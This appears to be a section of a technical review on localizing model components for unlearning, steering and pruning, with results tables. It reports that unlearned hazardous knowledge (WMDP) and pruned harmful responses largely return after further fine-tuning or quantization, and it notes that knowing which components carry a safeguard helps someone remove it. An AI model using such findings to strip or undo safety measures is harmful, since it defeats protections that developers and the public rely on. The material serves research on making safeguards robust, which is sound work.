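In a retest from October 2026, *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe studied a behaviour instead of a fact. Their agents asked needless questions, such as "Which draft?" when there was only one. In each of five model families, they found a layer where changing the activations along one direction made the agents act instead of asking in 72% to 100% of these cases. Changing them along random directions at the same layers had this effect in none.

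They then trained two versions of each model on the same corrections, one that could change only the layers around that site and one that could change all layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted version passed every test on three sets of data, while the unrestricted version failed all three times because it also dropped too many necessary questions. In three other families the restricted version failed and the unrestricted one usually passed, and in Phi-4 the outcome depended on the random seed. Knowing exactly where the decision could be changed at run time therefore did not tell them which layers to train. Zavattari and colleagues had written down two rules for predicting which models would suit a restricted edit, and both failed.

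### Random parameters in unlearning

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning. They first compared three methods of choosing neurons against random selection. Each method selected 10% of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, and training could change only those neurons' output weights. The data came from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors.

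The table shows two measures, and higher is better for both. The first is the area under a curve of forgetting against retention. The second is TOFU's forget quality when utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Before unlearning, forget quality was −20.4 for Llama and −21.1 for OLMo.

| Choice of neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529, −14.9 | 0.582, −14.1 |
| Activation size | 0.522, −16.8 | 0.542, −14.4 |
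| MemFlex (gradients) | 0.491, −16.0 | 0.508, −16.5 |
| WAGLE (gradients and weights) | 0.525, −16.6 | 0.517, −15.2 |

The random choice did best on every measure. But the three methods might simply have failed to find the right neurons, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the answer:

1. They trained all of a model's weights on the facts to be retained.
2. They picked a random 10% of the neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights on the facts to be forgotten. Whatever the model learned about those facts had to be there.
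3. They unlearned the facts twice, once by changing those same weights and once by changing a different random 10%.

They repeated this with five seeds, four unlearning methods and two models. On the first measure, the true region did better in four of the eight combinations of method and model, and the wrong region did better in the other four. The average differences were at most 0.007, smaller than the variation between seeds, and no p-value on either measure was below 0.3. Even when they trained the model to copy the internal outputs of a model that had never seen the forgotten facts, the wrong region did about as well as the true one.

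The experiment confined facts to a tenth of the neurons, which ordinary training doesn't do, and it left out attention heads. It measured the model only immediately after unlearning, so it doesn't show whether the facts would come back.

Steering gave a similar result. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) re-examined ITI, which picks the heads whose outputs best reveal whether an answer is truthful. With ITI's own steering vectors, its 16 heads worked far better than 16 random heads. With vectors optimised by training, the random heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then optimised 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, changing that head alone worked as well as training the output weights of all 1,024 heads. ITI would not have ranked any of the five highly.

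The choice of components therefore seems to matter most when the edit is crude. The repairs of reasoning loops also fit this pattern, since when enough weights were trained, random positions worked nearly as well as chosen ones.

### Evidence that the right weights matter

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *LACUNA*. They trained the personal details of invented people into known weights. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on a group's details could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all of the eligible weights. They chose three groups whose details the model should forget and three whose details it should retain.

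They then checked whether unlearning methods had changed the right weights. Their precision score is the probability that a weight holding the unwanted details shows more sign of targeted change than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they ran a simple unlearning method that was told which weights to change, called the oracle. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model, which has about a billion weights:

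| Method | Precision | Forget set still correct | Retain set correct | Change on ARC-Easy (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −6 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −18 points |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | +2 points |

SimNPO made the model forget most of the addresses, although its precision in changing the right weights was barely above chance. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the right weights aren't necessary for forgetting. The methods differed after further fine-tuning on other people's details, when the oracle's model revealed the fewest forgotten email addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the oracle and SimNPO held up equally well.

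Unlike Lee and colleagues, Boglioni and colleagues did not run a control that applies the same training to an equally large set of wrong weights. The oracle and SimNPO also use different training objectives, so some of the advantage could come from the objective or from changing fewer weights. Adding Lee and colleagues' control to LACUNA's test after fine-tuning would separate these explanations.

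Two other studies support careful selection in models that learned their facts normally. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that robustness differed starkly depending on the method used to locate components. The paper's 2024 version gives a possible reason. Some feed-forward layers retrieve a fact and write it into the residual stream, and later components extract the answer. If unlearning changes only the later components, the fact is still in the stream, where another component could read it. An earlier workshop paper, *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, reports that facts were harder to relearn when unlearning targeted particular recall mechanisms than when it used no localisation.

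*KUDA* (2026) used causal tracing to choose layers for unlearning. Unlearning balanced forgetting and utility much better in layers where the feed-forward block had a strong traced effect than in layers where attention had one. So tracing may be useful for choosing where to unlearn, even though it predicts little about editing single facts.

### What comes back after further training

Unlearned knowledge often returns. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, unlearned hazardous knowledge from two models, fine-tuned them further and tested them on questions that this training had not included. The figures are accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, first after unlearning and then after the further training:

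| Method | Llama-3-8B (65.6% originally) | Zephyr-7B (59.2% originally) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.2% → 66.8% | 35.0% → 57.3% |
| Gradient difference | 30.5% → 62.4% | 26.8% → 52.2% |
| RMU | 29.9% → 64.9% | 24.8% → 56.7% |
| NPO | 35.6% → 58.4% | 41.4% → 49.7% |
| KUnBR | 29.2% → 38.8% | 23.6% → 42.7% |

In Llama, gradient ascent and KUnBR looked identical after unlearning, but only KUnBR's result mostly lasted. KUnBR, the researchers' own method, groups neighbouring layers into blocks and ranks the blocks by the size of their gradients on the forget set. It moves the top blocks from a partly unlearned model into the original model, freezes everything else and continues unlearning in those blocks. This is meant to stop other layers from merely hiding the knowledge. Because KUnBR changes both the choice of blocks and the training procedure, the table doesn't show how much the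 choice contributes.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers a reason for such recoveries. In five languages, unlearning hardly changed the activations in the first two-thirds of the layers, though the shift was slightly larger for Chinese. The main changes were in the later layers, so most of the model's internal encoding of the knowledge stayed intact.

Selecting very few components helps protect utility but may make the removed knowledge easier to recover. *FIT to Forget* (2026) argues that overly sparse updates, or updates to the same few layers every time, leave knowledge elsewhere in the model. Its method ranks the layers again for every unlearning request. Knowing which few components carry a safeguard also helps someone remove it.

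The effects of pruning aren't permanent either. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers pruned the weights that models used to produce harmful responses. Further fine-tuning partly restored those responses, but more of them were useless in practice than those from unpruned models given the same fine-tuning. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that pruned mathematics and coding models also recovered with training. After retraining, one coding model did better with 10% or 15% of its neurons removed than with 5% removed, so removing more doesn't always make recovery harder.

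The data used for later training can matter more than which weights unlearning changed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that recovery depended mainly on how closely the new training text's sentence structure resembled that of the forgotten text. This was true whether unlearning had changed all the weights or only a small set of added ones.

Quantization can undo unlearning without any training, because rounding erases small changes. Suppose the storage format rounds weights to the nearest 0.1. Changing a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 then has no effect, since both round to 0.5, but a change from 0.52 to 0.58 survives as 0.6. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) therefore concentrates unlearning in a few layers, so that each weight there can change more. It chooses the layers with the largest ratio of forget-set gradient to retain-set gradient. The paper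 reports that less of the unwanted knowledge returned after quantization to 8 and 4 bits per weight than with competing methods. A random set of layers might provide some of this benefit, since it comes from larger changes to individual weights.

### How stable selections are

A selection that depends on chance features of the data is unlikely to keep working when the model or its use changes. Some selections are fairly stable, like the refusal heads that largely stayed the same across samples of prompts. Others change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three phrasings, and the strongest layer was different for each (16, 12 and 20).

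Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, measured the uncertainty for single weights in image classifiers. To a first approximation, a weight is safe to change if moving it in one direction helps both forgetting and utility. Its two gradients must therefore have the same sign. But each batch of data gives only a noisy estimate of them. If p and q are the probabilities that the true gradients are positive, the probability that their signs agree is

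pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = q = 0.9, the probability of agreement is 0.82, but if either gradient is as likely to be positive as negative, the probability is 0.5 regardless of the other gradient. In a typical batch, about a quarter of the weights were probably safe to change, a quarter were probably unsafe, and for the remaining half there was almost no evidence either way. A mask that includes those uncertain weights will differ from batch to batch, so Dine and colleagues select only weights whose probability of agreement is high.

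Selections also differ because many of them are almost equally good. For example, tiny differences in the score could determine which of Wang and Veitch's five interchangeable heads a solver returns. This does no harm if the developer only wants the behaviour to change, but it matters if they conclude that the selected head is where the model represents truthfulness.

There is little evidence on whether a selection transfers between models. Zavattari and colleagues found that the most effective layer was 55% of the way through two models, 66% through a third, and 78% and 81% through the others, so copying a position from one family to another would often have failed. Park and Jo studied a more closely related pair, Qwen2.5 and the diffusion model Dream, which was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights. The best region for editing carried over, but edits with answers several tokens long worked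 much less well in the diffusion models they tested. Developers should therefore retest the old selection after a model update, even if the new model was built from the old one.

### How a stronger solver can choose worse

A solver tends to pick masks that the surrogate scores too high, as in the search for biased attention heads. The more masks it searches, the larger the overestimate can be. Suppose 1,000 masks are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The mask with the best score will then appear about 6.5 points better than it is. With a million masks, it will appear about 9.7 points better.

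Besides overestimating a mask's effect, the solver can choose a worse mask than a weak search would. Suppose 100 masks are similar to the surrogate's training data, each with a true safety effect of 50 and a prediction error of about 1 point. Another 10,000 masks are unlike the training data, with a true effect of 40 and errors of about 5 points. The highest predicted effect will be about 52.5 among the familiar masks and about 59 among the unfamiliar ones. A solver that finds the mask with the highest prediction therefore achieves a true effect of 40, while a local search that stays among the familiar masks achieves 50. Real masks share components, so their errors are correlated and this problem is usually smaller.

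A systematic error is worse because more data won't remove it. KUnBR's gradient score rose sharply in the last two layers. Guo, Wen and colleagues suspected that this reflected the layers' role in producing output rather than the knowledge they held, so they excluded both layers by hand. A solver maximising the raw score would have selected them.

Small calibration sets cause the same problem even without a surrogate. Zavattari and colleagues used training data to choose a layer in OLMo-3, and intervening there changed 72% of the needless questions in the test data. If they had chosen the layer by its test results, they would have reported 80%, even with only a few layers to choose from. A search over thousands of heads has far more chances to fit the quirks of its prompts.

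### Making a selection more reliable

The basic protection is to choose the components before looking at the test data, as Zavattari and colleagues did. A safety intervention should be tested on new phrasings and languages, and again after the fine-tuning and quantization that the model will go through.

A developer who tests several of the solver's best masks on the real model should use one set of data to choose among them and another to report the result. Repeating the search on different samples shows which components are selected often, but keeping only those can discard useful ones. If two heads are interchangeable, each may appear in only half the selections. A rule that requires 80% would drop both, even if they are backups for each other and must be changed together.

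Another remedy is to optimise the worst case. Let Sⱼ(x) be the estimated safety effect of mask x on calibration set j, where the sets cover different languages, phrasings or tasks. The problem is to

maximise t

subject to Sⱼ(x) ≥ t for every j,

along with the usual limits on the budget and lost utility. If one mask scores 60 and 10 on two sets and another scores 32 and 30, an average favours the first and the worst case favours the second. Integer programming suits this form well, since each calibration set adds only one constraint, which is linear if the surrogate is. However, one noisy or badly chosen set can then determine the whole selection. The constraints could also include performance after fine-tuning, but each check would require a training run, so a developer could afford this only for the last few candidates.
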